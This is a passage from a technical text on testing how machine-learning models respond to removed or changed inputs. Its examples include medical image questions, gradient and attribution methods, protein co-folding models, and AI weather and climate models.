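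The comparison between the exams is fairer when it covers only the questions that the models got wrong without the image. With the image, the commercial models correctly answered 48% of these questions in the physicians' exam and 62% in the nurses' exam. This difference is modest compared with the sevenfold difference in the drop, and the nurses' figure comes from only 36 questions. For the specialised medical models, the figure for the physicians' exam is 19%, about what they would get by guessing again.

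The newest model in these studies is GPT-5.6 Sol. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, tested it on 286 illustrated questions from Polish exams for medical specialists, without telling it when an image was missing. They had classified 140 questions as depending mainly on the image. Of the other 146, they judged that 15 needed only the text and that 131 needed both. They ran the model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and on:

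| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly image, without it | Mainly image, with it | Other questions, without image | Other questions, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 42.9% | 72.1% | 82.2% | 83.6% |
| Reasoning on | 54.3% | 73.6% | 80.8% | 84.2% |

The model used the images, since removing them lowered its accuracy on questions that depend mainly on the image by 29 points without reasoning and 19 points with it. The drop was smaller with reasoning almost entirely because reasoning raised the accuracy without images. A smaller drop is therefore compatible with a model that reads images just as well and infers more from the text.

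Removing the image made little difference on the other 146 questions, although Pokrywka and colleagues had judged that 131 of them needed it. Human judgement of whether a question needs its image is evidently not a reliable guide to whether a model needs it, and this also applies to the 175 NEJM questions. The options alone can help a model a lot in finding the answer. On a separate set of text-only exam questions, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right answer 42.9% of the time when it saw only the five options.

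Pokrywka and colleagues conclude that current models make too little use of visual evidence, partly because even with the image, every model did worse on the questions that depend mainly on it. Those questions may be harder, though. Human candidates averaged 70.1% on the illustrated questions for which their answers were available, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, but testing whether the image-dependent questions are harder would require human scores for each type of question.

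The models may also have memorised answers, because the questions come from exams held between 2023 and 2026, which the exam centre publishes afterwards. Pokrywka and colleagues checked for this by asking models to pick out a question's original wording from among paraphrases, and they considered the problem negligible. But they checked only one model from each family, and OpenAI's was GPT-5.4-nano, which is much smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, they could compare its accuracy without images on exams held before and after its training data were collected. If it had memorised the answers, it should do worse on the later exams.

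## Changing an input slightly

Removing an image can show that a model uses it, but not how the model would respond if a tumour in the image were slightly larger. To find that out, the tester makes a small change to the input and measures the slope, which is the change in the output per unit of change in the input.

For an input x₁, with the other inputs held fixed, the finite difference is

( f(x₁ + h, x₂) − f(x₁, x₂) ) / h

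where h is the step. As the step shrinks towards zero, the finite difference approaches the derivative of the output with respect to x₁. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each input. If the output is x₁² and x₁ is 3, a step of 1 gives 7, a step of 0.1 gives 6.1, and the derivative is 6. Stepping in both directions and dividing by 2h is usually more accurate. Here a step of 1 each way gives (16 − 4)/2, which is exactly 6.

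Software can compute the whole gradient for an example in a single backward pass through the network, but this requires access to the weights. Finite differences require only the outputs but take more computation. With 50 inputs and 1,000 examples, stepping each input up and down takes 100,000 predictions, compared with 1,000 backward passes.

### Scale and step size

The test has five steps:

1. Put the inputs on comparable scales, usually by dividing each by its standard deviation in the data.
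2. Choose a step, such as a tenth of a standard deviation.
3. In one example, move one input up and then down by the step, leaving the others alone.
4. Divide the difference between the two outputs by the total distance moved.
5. Repeat for many examples and for each input, then summarise the slopes.

Changing each of the shop's two inputs by one standard deviation makes their effects comparable. The slopes were 3 kilowatt-hours per hour and 2 per degree. Over the four days, the standard deviations are 1 hour and 4.5 degrees, so the prediction moves by 3 kilowatt-hours for the hours and 8.9 for the temperature. The temperature now ranks first, as it did under shuffling.

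The standard deviation is a poor unit for an input with a few extreme values. If 9,999 values are 0 or 1 and one is 10,000, the standard deviation is 100, although nearly all the examples differ by at most 1. A slope per standard deviation then greatly overstates the input's usual effect. This may have happened in the study of three-dimensional spaces by Robinson and colleagues. On their full dataset, the gradient ranked the largest number in the series third of ten quantities, while neither shuffling nor SHAP placed it in the top three. They had standardised the inputs, so each gradient was a slope per standard deviation, and this input had a skewness of 49 (a symmetric distribution has 0). They caution that gradients did not always favour such inputs.

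If the step is too small, the test measures rounding error. In one common 16-bit number format, values near 33 are 1/32 apart. Adding 0.001 hours to Monday should raise the shop's prediction from 33 to 33.003, but the computer rounds this back to 33, so the slope appears to be zero. If the prediction before rounding is about halfway between two available numbers, the same step could make the rounded prediction jump by 1/32, giving a slope of about 31. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, moved inputs by up to 10% of their range in the data and got similar results with limits from 1% to 50%. With smaller limits, the output sometimes did not change.

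A very small step can also measure roughness that has no practical effect. Suppose the output is x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Its derivative swings between −9 and 11, but increasing x by 1 raises the output by 0.98 to 1.02. A step of 0.1 gives slopes between 0.8 and 1.2, which describe the model much better.

If the step is too large, the changed example no longer resembles the data. This happens at smaller steps when inputs are correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, x₁ typically lies within 0.44 standard deviations of the value predicted from x₂, so moving x₁ alone by a full standard deviation produces an unusual pair. It is sensible to try several steps, such as 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 standard deviations, and to report the slope for each if they differ noticeably.

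### Saturation

Flat stretches, where a slope near zero hides an input's importance, are common in classifiers. Many convert a raw score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which flattens out near 0 and 1. Researchers call this flattening saturation. If the score is 10x − 5, the outputs and slopes are:

| x | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.076 | 0.70 |
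| 0.5 | 0.500 | 2.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.924 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.07 |

Moving x from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 0.99. The slope at x = 1 is only 0.07, so multiplying it by the distance gives an estimated drop of just 0.07.

Measuring the raw score instead of the probability solves the problem for this model, because the score's slope is 10 everywhere. It doesn't help if units inside the network have saturated, since the raw score can then be flat too.

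Integrated gradients, one of the attribution methods that did no better than random in remove and retrain, was designed for this situation. It averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the example and multiplies the average by the distance. Between 0 and 1, averaging four evenly spaced slopes gives 0.98, close to the true change of 0.99. The result depends on the baseline, just as removal depends on the replacement value. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mentions that multiplying the gradient by the input can also address saturation, but here that gives 0.07 × 1, which is still 0.07. With a single input, it is simpler to run the model at 1 and at 0 and compare the outputs.

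The opposite error occurs when an input has a steep slope but hardly varies. Suppose the shop's network also receives the frequency of the mains supply, with a multiplier of 20 kilowatt-hours per hertz, a far steeper slope than those for the hours and the temperature. If the frequency has a standard deviation of 0.02 hertz, it typically moves the prediction by only 0.4 kilowatt-hours. The multiplier is also doubtful, because the frequency would vary too little in the training data to determine it reliably.

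### Averaging over many examples

In 1991, the statistician Max Morris proposed studying computer models through finite differences at many randomly chosen points. He called these differences elementary effects. For each input, their average measures the input's typical effect, and their standard deviation shows how much that effect depends on the starting point and on the other inputs.

Signed slopes can cancel out in an average, just as signed attributions can. In the earlier model of a building's energy use, (t − 15)², with half the days at 5 °C and half at 25 °C, the slope is −20 on the cold days and 20 on the hot ones, so the average slope is 0 but the average absolute slope is 20. Shuffling the temperatures also fails to show that the model relies on them, because the output is 100 at both. A small change does show it, since raising 25 °C to 26 °C raises the output to 121.

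Derivative-based measures avoid cancellation by averaging squared slopes. Borgonovo and colleagues also multiply this average by the input's variance and divide it by the output's variance, so the units no longer matter. For the shop, the results are 0.10 for the hours (9 × 1/89) and 0.90 for the temperature (4 × 20/89). The two values add up to 1 because the model is linear and the inputs are uncorrelated over the four days, but they generally wouldn't if the inputs were correlated.

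Averaging slopes over examples doesn't solve the problem of saturation if every example lies on a flat part of the curve. If x in the logistic model is always 0 or 1, every slope is 0.07, even though the output rises from 0.007 to 0.993 when x changes from 0 to 1.

A steep slope also doesn't show that an input is statistically associated with the target. Suppose one microphone records speech plus background noise and another records only the noise. A model that subtracts the second recording from the first recovers the speech perfectly. The slope for the second microphone is −1, although its recording has no association with the speech. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, permutation importance and SHAP among the methods that give weight to suppressors, and treats this as a defect. But the slope correctly measures how the model's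 output responds to the second microphone, and unplugging that microphone would make the prediction worse.

### Fragile maps and adversarial changes

A gradient map shows the slope for every pixel of an image. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested how stable these maps are on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They moved every pixel up or down at random by 8 brightness levels, which is hard to see. The network's labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The share was also below 30% for integrated gradients and a third method, DeepLIFT.

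This measure makes the maps look less stable than they are, because it counts a shift to a neighbouring pixel as a complete miss. The random changes left the overall shape of the maps much the same. Changes designed to disrupt the maps had a greater effect. One such change to a photograph of a lorry moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the lorry, although the network still classified the picture as a lorry.

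Ghorbani and colleagues point out that both maps are correct, since each gives the slopes at its own image. The network's slopes change abruptly between two nearly identical images, much as in the sine example. A single gradient map is therefore weak evidence about how the network would respond to any change large enough to matter.

They attribute part of this fragility to the large number of inputs, which also makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs altered imperceptibly to make a network give a wrong answer. Suppose a linear classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one pixel by 0.02 changes the score by 0.0002. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.02 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 2, which could easily reverse the classification. If the attacker instead chose each pixel's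 direction at random, the score would typically change by only 0.02.

An adversarial test measures the effect of the worst combination of small changes, a combination that almost never occurs in ordinary data. A successful attack is important for security, but it doesn't show that any of the altered pixels is important. An input can also be important even if small changes to it barely affect the output. For example, the output of the logistic model depends on x alone, but moving x from 1 to 0.98 lowers it by only 0.001.

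### Maps that ignore the model

Adebayo and colleagues found that some maps barely depend on the model they are supposed to explain. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and compared the maps before and after. The plain gradient maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model.

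The maps from integrated gradients were misleading in another way. Their positive and negative values stopped matching the originals almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible because the method multiplies slopes by pixel values. Someone judging by eye could mistake a map of a useless network for a sensible explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that the result depends on the task. If the digit is the only thing in an image, a trained network and a random one might both respond mainly to the digit, so a good method would give similar maps for both. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks that ruled this out. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to identify the digit, and another the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted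 the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from those of a random network.

This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a model has learned. However, Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps by eye, the kind of judgement that Adebayo and colleagues had warned about. Their result also doesn't help with ordinary photographs, where the method gave the same map for a trained network and a random one. Finite differences don't have this problem, because the tester calculates them from the model's own outputs.

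### An impossibility theorem

People often use attributions to predict how a model would respond to a change, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such inferences can be no better than guessing. One example they cite is an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion for admitting patients had no effect on the estimated benefit.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores for an example add up to the difference between the model's output for that example and its average output over a baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

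A model with one input is enough to see the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0, the example is at 1, and the tester wants to know what happens between 0.8 and 1.2. By completeness, the attribution must equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. These four models follow straight lines between the points shown:

| Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Attribution | Response near 1 |
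|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | Rises |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | Falls |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | Rises |

Changing an input slightly can raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged even if the input's attribution is 1, and the output can change steeply even if the attribution is 0.

The general theorem makes two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around the example, with part of the baseline lying outside the range that the tester is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do. Now take any rule that uses the attribution to decide, for example, whether the output responds to the input. Its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports no response, and its sensitivity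 is the probability that it detects a response, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5.

The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not prove that attributions mislead for a particular trained network, which may be much smoother than the worst-case model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average performance. For a family of simple curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested rules that used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Rules based on SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME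 sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

These experiments are less damaging to SHAP than they appear. In the shop's linear model, the average is 10 opening hours, so the hours get a SHAP value of −3 on a day with 9 and +3 on a day with 11. Raising the hours raises the prediction on both days. The experiments inferred the direction of the response from the sign of the SHAP value, which would fail even here, though dividing the value by the hours' difference from the average would recover the correct slope. The image tests also changed one pixel at a time, which few testers would want to do. The theorem avoids the first weakness because it covers every rule, including those that divide by this difference.

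*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies to very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also finds that scoring those inputs as a group avoids the problem. It describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as being about complex functions, but the models in the table above need only one bend.

The theorem does not apply to direct testing, because it measures the model's output over the range of inputs that interests the tester. An attribution from a complete method mixes the model's behaviour in that range with its behaviour at the baseline, which may be far away. The gradient does not use a baseline either, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly.

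Suppose a tester wants to know whether changing an input by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. The tester tries n random values within that range and reports a response if any of them changes the output by more than ε. If the model ignores the input, this never gives a false alarm. If the model does respond, the probability of detecting it in the least favourable case is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

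where L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect a response with a probability of 92%. If the slope could be as steep as 10, the same certainty would take about 60 runs, and for a large network the steepest possible slope is usually unknown. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, with the same values of ε, δ and L, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

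## Comparing the response with known physics

A tester needs knowledge from outside the model to judge whether it responds correctly to an input. The tester uses that knowledge to write down the correct response before changing the input, then compares the model's response with it. We can call this an expected-response test.

The expectation can be a direction, a size, or no change at all. A pendulum provides examples of all three. The time it takes to swing back and forth is proportional to the square root of its length and doesn't depend on its weight. Suppose a network predicts this time from length and weight:

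| Change | Correct time | Network's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | Right |
| Length raised from 1 m to 4 m | 4.0 s | 3.1 s | Right direction, wrong size |
| Weight doubled | 2.0 s | 2.4 s | Should not have changed |

Shuffling would show that the network relies on both inputs, but not that it responds incorrectly to both. Perhaps the longer pendulums in the training data were also heavier, so the network learned to predict part of the effect of length from weight.

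The main objection to these tests is that the changed input may lie outside the training data. A failure might then mean only that the model works within a limited range, not that it ignores the input or has learned the wrong relation.

### Breaking a protein's binding site

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in the protein. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the position of a small molecule, called a ligand, bound to it. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four of these models (AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1) in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. They altered the pocket so that the ligand should no longer bind.

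Their first protein was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They selected the 11 amino acids whose side chains come within 3.5 ångströms of the ATP (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and replaced all 11 in three different ways. To check their expectations, they also simulated how the atoms would move under physical forces:

| Replacement | Intended effect | Simulated probability that ATP is bound |
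|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.61 |
| Glycine, which has almost no side chain | Removes the contacts that hold the ATP | 0.42 |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and avoids water | Removes the contacts and fills the pocket | 0.00 |
| Amino acids of very different size and polarity | Changes the pocket's shape and chemistry | 0.00 |

Before the changes, all four models placed the ATP about where it belongs, with errors from 0.2 ångströms for AlphaFold 3 to 2.2 for RoseTTAFold All-Atom. With glycine substituted, all four still placed it there. With phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept the ATP entirely inside the pocket, and the other two moved it but kept it nearby. With dissimilar amino acids, the models again placed it in the original site. Several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

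With the glycine replacement, the simulated probability of binding fell only from 0.61 to 0.42, so a model that leaves the ATP in place could be right. The other two replacements give much stronger evidence of failure, because the simulated ATP never stayed bound.

All four models had been trained on CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, a protein bound to an inhibitor that was in none of the training sets. They replaced seven amino acids, and AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 predicted nearly the same position for the inhibitor each time. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had misplaced the inhibitor even in the unaltered protein, so its later errors are weak evidence of how the changes affected its predictions.

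They then altered the pockets of 285 protein–ligand complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. With each type of replacement, more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly (within 2 ångströms) stayed where they were. The model's confidence scores were little help in identifying these cases. Among complexes scoring above 80 out of 100, the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its original position in 78% of cases without changes to the pocket and in 42% to 52% with them. The University of Basel's announcement, *AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025), attributes the result to "the models", but this larger experiment tested only AlphaFold 3.

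### What the reviewers objected to

The journal's *Peer Review File* shows that the first version of the study covered only two proteins, CDK2 and glucose dehydrogenase. One reviewer, Carlos Outeiral, called it "at best a compilation of two case studies" and asked for a larger set. In response, Masters and colleagues added the 285 complexes and MEK1, which satisfied all three reviewers on this point.

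Another reviewer wanted to count only predictions with confidence above 90, because AlphaFold 3's confidence had dropped below that level after the changes. Masters and colleagues replied that fewer than 5% of the 285 unaltered complexes scored above 90, although about 80% of the predictions for them were correct. A threshold of 90 would therefore discard nearly all the correct predictions as well.

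Two further objections have only partial answers. There is no laboratory evidence that the altered proteins fail to bind their ligands, and the simulations cover only a few of these proteins. The models were also designed for pairs known to bind. They always place the ligand somewhere, so their output can indicate non-binding only indirectly, through a different placement or lower confidence.

Failing the test also doesn't show that a network has memorised patterns, because a crude physical calculation can fail it too. In their reply to the reviewers, Masters and colleagues used a fast physics-based method to estimate the binding energy of the predicted structures. The estimated binding was stronger in the pocket full of phenylalanine (−236 kilojoules per mole) than in the original pocket (−194).

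The models may have failed partly because the test changed only some of the relevant inputs. Most co-folding models also receive the sequences of related proteins and the known structures of similar ones, which a program retrieves from databases. Masters and colleagues note that a search with the altered protein probably finds the same relatives as a search with the original, so much of the input stays the same. They told the reviewers that Chai-1 fails even though it doesn't use the related sequences, which suggests this is not the whole explanation. Running the other models without the retrieved data, or making the same replacements in that data, would test the explanation directly.

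Masters and colleagues also changed the ligand, adding methyl groups to glucose one at a time to block the hydrogen bonds that hold it in glucose dehydrogenase. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which they describe as the expected response. But in their simulations, the probability of binding fell only from 0.91 to 0.81 with one methyl group, then to 0.06 with two. Compared with the simulations, Chai-1 moved the glucose too early. AlphaFold 3 was closer to them, because it barely moved the glucose at first and then shifted it gradually. Boltz-1 still placed the glucose near its original site when methyl groups blocked every position.

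In another series, they replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with one, two or three positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. In simulations, the altered ligand never stayed bound. One positive group made little difference to any model's prediction. With three, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the charged end partly out of the pocket, while the other two models' predictions hardly changed.

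### New ligands in a familiar pocket

Co-folding models can fail these tests and still be useful. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested three such models on Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They had X-ray structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, all unpublished when the models were trained, and 489 were clear enough to serve as a reference. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their real positions, and Boltz-2 placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a conventional program that fits ligands into a fixed protein structure, placed 40%.

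These ligands all bind in the same pocket, and up to 326 structures of Mac1 with other ligands were public before the training cutoffs. A model that always puts ligands in that pocket would therefore get the location right every time, though not necessarily the orientation. Masters and colleagues tested whether the models' predictions change when a pocket can no longer bind its ligand, and the Mac1 set includes no such case.

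Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relation between AlphaFold 3's accuracy and how closely a ligand resembled those in the training data. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that accuracy strongly tracked similarity to the training data on a broader benchmark. The two results are compatible if familiarity with the pocket matters more than familiarity with the ligand, because Kim and colleagues used the same Mac1 pocket throughout.

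The Mac1 data also contain a natural expected-response test, because some ligands change the protein's shape when they bind, and experiments recorded these changes. In 20 of the X-ray structures, a loop had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted this in none of them. In 19 others, part of the protein's backbone had twisted, and AlphaFold 3 predicted 4 of these twists, along with 8 that hadn't occurred. The ligands are ordinary products of drug research, so the failure is harder to attribute to bizarre inputs. However, Kim and colleagues caution that how the proteins packed in the crystal may have helped cause some of the changes.

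### A warmer ocean

Range matters even more for climate models, because people want to use them for conditions that have not yet occurred. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models of the atmosphere. Each takes sea surface temperature as input and simulates the air over land and sea. With small exceptions, the models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2014. Two tests raised the sea surface temperature everywhere, one by 2 °C and the other by 4 °C.

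Nobody has observed such a world, so the expectation comes from physics-based climate models. In these, the air over the sea warms by about as much as the water, and the land warms more. The AI models disagreed widely:

| Models | Response to the warmer sea |
|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Close to the expected warming, with more over land |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | General warming, without the extra warming over land |
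| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |

The AI models in the last row do respond to sea temperature. They generally did well at reproducing how El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, affects air temperature. The training data include sea temperatures like those during El Niño, but not an ocean that is warmer everywhere.

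Even so, the limited range of the training data doesn't fully explain the cooling. ACE2.1-ERA5 and MD-1.5 also had trouble reproducing the gradual warming from 1979 to 2014, which was in their training data, so their response to slow, worldwide sea warming was already too weak within that range. The limited range better explains the results of cBottle-1.3, which followed the warming fairly well up to 2014 and underestimated it only afterwards.

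The rules of the comparison may have contributed by excluding carbon dioxide as an input. They did so because a model could infer the date from its steady rise and memorise when particular events happened. Henn and colleagues note that a similar version of ACE2 that did receive carbon dioxide had captured the warming trend. But that version could have followed the trend through carbon dioxide instead of sea temperature, so its success is weak evidence that it responds correctly to sea temperature.

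The networks also need a "sea temperature" over land, and the developers chose different fill values. cBottle-1.3 always used 290 kelvin (about 17 °C), even when the sea was 4 °C warmer, which created an unfamiliar contrast at every coast. DLESyM's fill values were interpolated from the surrounding seas, so they rose with the sea. Its warming over land may therefore be partly a direct response to these warmer values, which makes its good result less convincing than NeuralGCM-HRD's. Henn and colleagues conclude that the fill values alone don't explain the pattern. ArchesWeather used fixed values and still warmed over land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 needed no fill values and cooled.

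### Disturbances that grow too slowly

An expected-response test can also use a change so small that range is not an issue. Weather is chaotic, so almost identical starting states eventually lead to different weather. In physics-based models, smaller initial differences grow faster because small-scale motions of the air amplify them quickly and spread them to larger scales. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

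If differences doubled every day, making the initial difference a thousand times smaller would add ten days to a useful forecast. But under the butterfly effect, each further reduction adds less time than the one before, so there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, credit Selz and Craig (2023) with discovering that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, and they found the same in their own models. Small differences in the starting winds grew, but at a rate that didn't depend on their size. For larger differences, the AI and physics-based models behaved alike, so a test that used only large differences would have missed the fault.

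The models were clearly sensitive to their starting state, but not in the way known physics predicts. A slightly altered starting state is as ordinary as the original, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the failure. Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced it to gaps in the training data. ERA5 omits the smallest air motions, and most AI weather models learn from snapshots taken 6 to 24 hours apart.

They tested this explanation on Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations that imitates the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at every tenth time step, had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step came close to reproducing it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse because they had also learned how quickly the fast variables amplify errors.

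A similar trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, a weather model with versions that use time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. In the 24-hour version, small differences grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. They grew rapidly in the 1-hour version, and faster when they were smaller, but its useful forecasts extended only 2.0 days ahead, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. The 1-hour version also produces unrealistically strong variations at the smallest scales, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that it has the true butterfly effect.

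Whether the missing effect is a defect depends on what the model is for. The 24-hour version is the better choice for forecasting next week as accurately as possible, but it is not a reliable guide to how much forecasts would improve with more precise measurements, because it would greatly overstate the gain.

### Noise, nonsense and true temperatures

Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, started a weather model from random numbers for every variable at every point on the globe, scaled to match the distributions of real data. After a few six-hour steps, its forecasts were smooth and coherent.

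No correct forecast exists for such a starting state, so this test cannot fully check the model's response against an expected one. It does show that a realistic-looking weather map is not evidence that the starting data supported it.

Lizerbram and colleagues also added random noise to the real starting state for Hurricane Florence in September 2018, running 30 forecasts at each noise level. Noise of up to 10% of each variable's standard deviation hardly affected the predicted track. Errors grew at noise levels of 20% and above, but even at 50% the storm moved in roughly the right direction. The researchers interpret this as resilience to imperfect data. The test is mild, because the noise was independent at each grid point and a hurricane covers hundreds of points. Averaging over 100 points reduces such noise tenfold, whereas real measurement errors often extend over a whole region.

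Shifting all the values of a variable in the same direction, instead of adding noise, made the forecasts nonsensical within a few steps. But the smallest shift was 2% of the variable's average, which for air pressure at sea level is about 20 hectopascals over the entire globe. Neither experiment shows how the model would handle a modest regional error. The forecast storm was also too weak at every noise level, including zero, so noise did not cause that fault.

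Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, designed a test with a clearer expected result. In the atmosphere, temperature, pressure and wind constrain one another. For example, a horizontal difference in temperature affects how the wind changes with height. A model that has learned these relations should be able to improve its winds if somebody corrects only its temperatures.

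In one study, researchers ran four AI weather models for 30 days, long enough that the forecasts no longer matched the actual weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced each model's temperatures with the true ones every six hours and compared its other variables with those of an uncorrected run. They repeated the test with winds. By their measure, the benefit to the variables they had not replaced was 52.2% for Prithvi WxC, 46.2% for Aurora, 42.6% for FourCastNet and 20.5% for GraphCast. The comparison between models is not entirely fair, because the true values for Prithvi WxC came from a different reconstruction of the weather.

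The inserted temperatures came from the same source as each model's training data, so each value was ordinary on its own. But at first they were paired with winds from different weather, and such combinations can be unfamiliar to a model, as shuffled inputs can. GraphCast became unstable when Diggikar and colleagues replaced its temperatures at all 37 levels of the atmosphere, but not when they left out the top 11. They also planned to insert temperatures from another source, to check that the models weren't merely responding to familiar data, but they report no results from that experiment.

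### Telling a limit of range from an ignored input

The most generally useful design is a graded series that starts inside the range of the training data and goes beyond it. Suppose the land should warm by 1.4 degrees for each degree of warming at sea. These made-up results would have different explanations:

| Sea warmed by | Expected warming on land | Model with a limited range | Model that ignores the sea | Model with the wrong relation |
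|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 °C | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 2 °C | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 4 °C | 5.6 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.6 |

A tester who tried only 4 °C would see the land cool in both the first and third models and could not tell them apart. The smaller steps show that the first model is reliable up to about 1 °C, while the third is wrong even at the smallest step.

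For proteins, the equivalent would be to replace one amino acid at a time, using replacements whose effect on binding is known from laboratory measurements. The CDK2 test made eleven replacements at once, which is far from anything in nature, so a model could fail this test and still correctly predict the effect of a single harmful mutation. But the failures show that the predicted position of the ATP depended little on the amino acids that hold it. If the models had used those amino acids but could not handle the unfamiliar combination, their predictions would probably have changed more, although a network can also default to a familiar answer.

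Retraining can show whether a network failed because of its architecture or its training data, provided that data for the unfamiliar range exist or can be simulated. The tester trains one network with those data and one without, then runs the same test on both. If only the first passes, the architecture can learn the relation, and the second network failed because it lacked the examples. The Lorenz 96 experiment made the same kind of comparison, but with and without fast variables rather than data from an unfamiliar range. For the climate models, a physics-based model could generate data for both the ordinary years and the warmer ones.

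Networks that predict river flow provide another case, to which Wi and Steinschneider applied a warming test in 2022. The expectation for such a test comes from a water budget. Over many years, the rain and snow that fall on a river basin must either run off or evaporate. Suppose that 1,000 millimetres fall each year, of which 600 run off and 400 evaporate. If the tester warms every day by 3 °C and leaves the rain and snow unchanged, evaporation should rise and runoff should fall. A network that predicts 650 millimetres of runoff implies that evaporation fell to 350 in a warmer climate, which is the wrong direction. (The rule needs adjusting for basins with glaciers, because melting ice adds water.)

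The network could make this mistake even if it uses temperature accurately on ordinary days. In a snowy basin, warm spring days bring meltwater, so the network may have learned that warmth raises the flow. This is true for a few weeks each year, but the amount of snow limits the total meltwater over the whole year.

Each of the warmer days may lie within the range of past temperatures, but a whole year of them may not. The tester can bring such a year into range by training the network on many basins, including some that are already 3 °C warmer but otherwise similar. If the network still predicts more runoff after warming, a lack of similarly warm years in the training data is unlikely to be the reason.

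## Removing and changing text given to language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes an answer by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. A tester can remove or change part of the text to see what an answer depends on, but text is harder to edit cleanly than a table of numbers.

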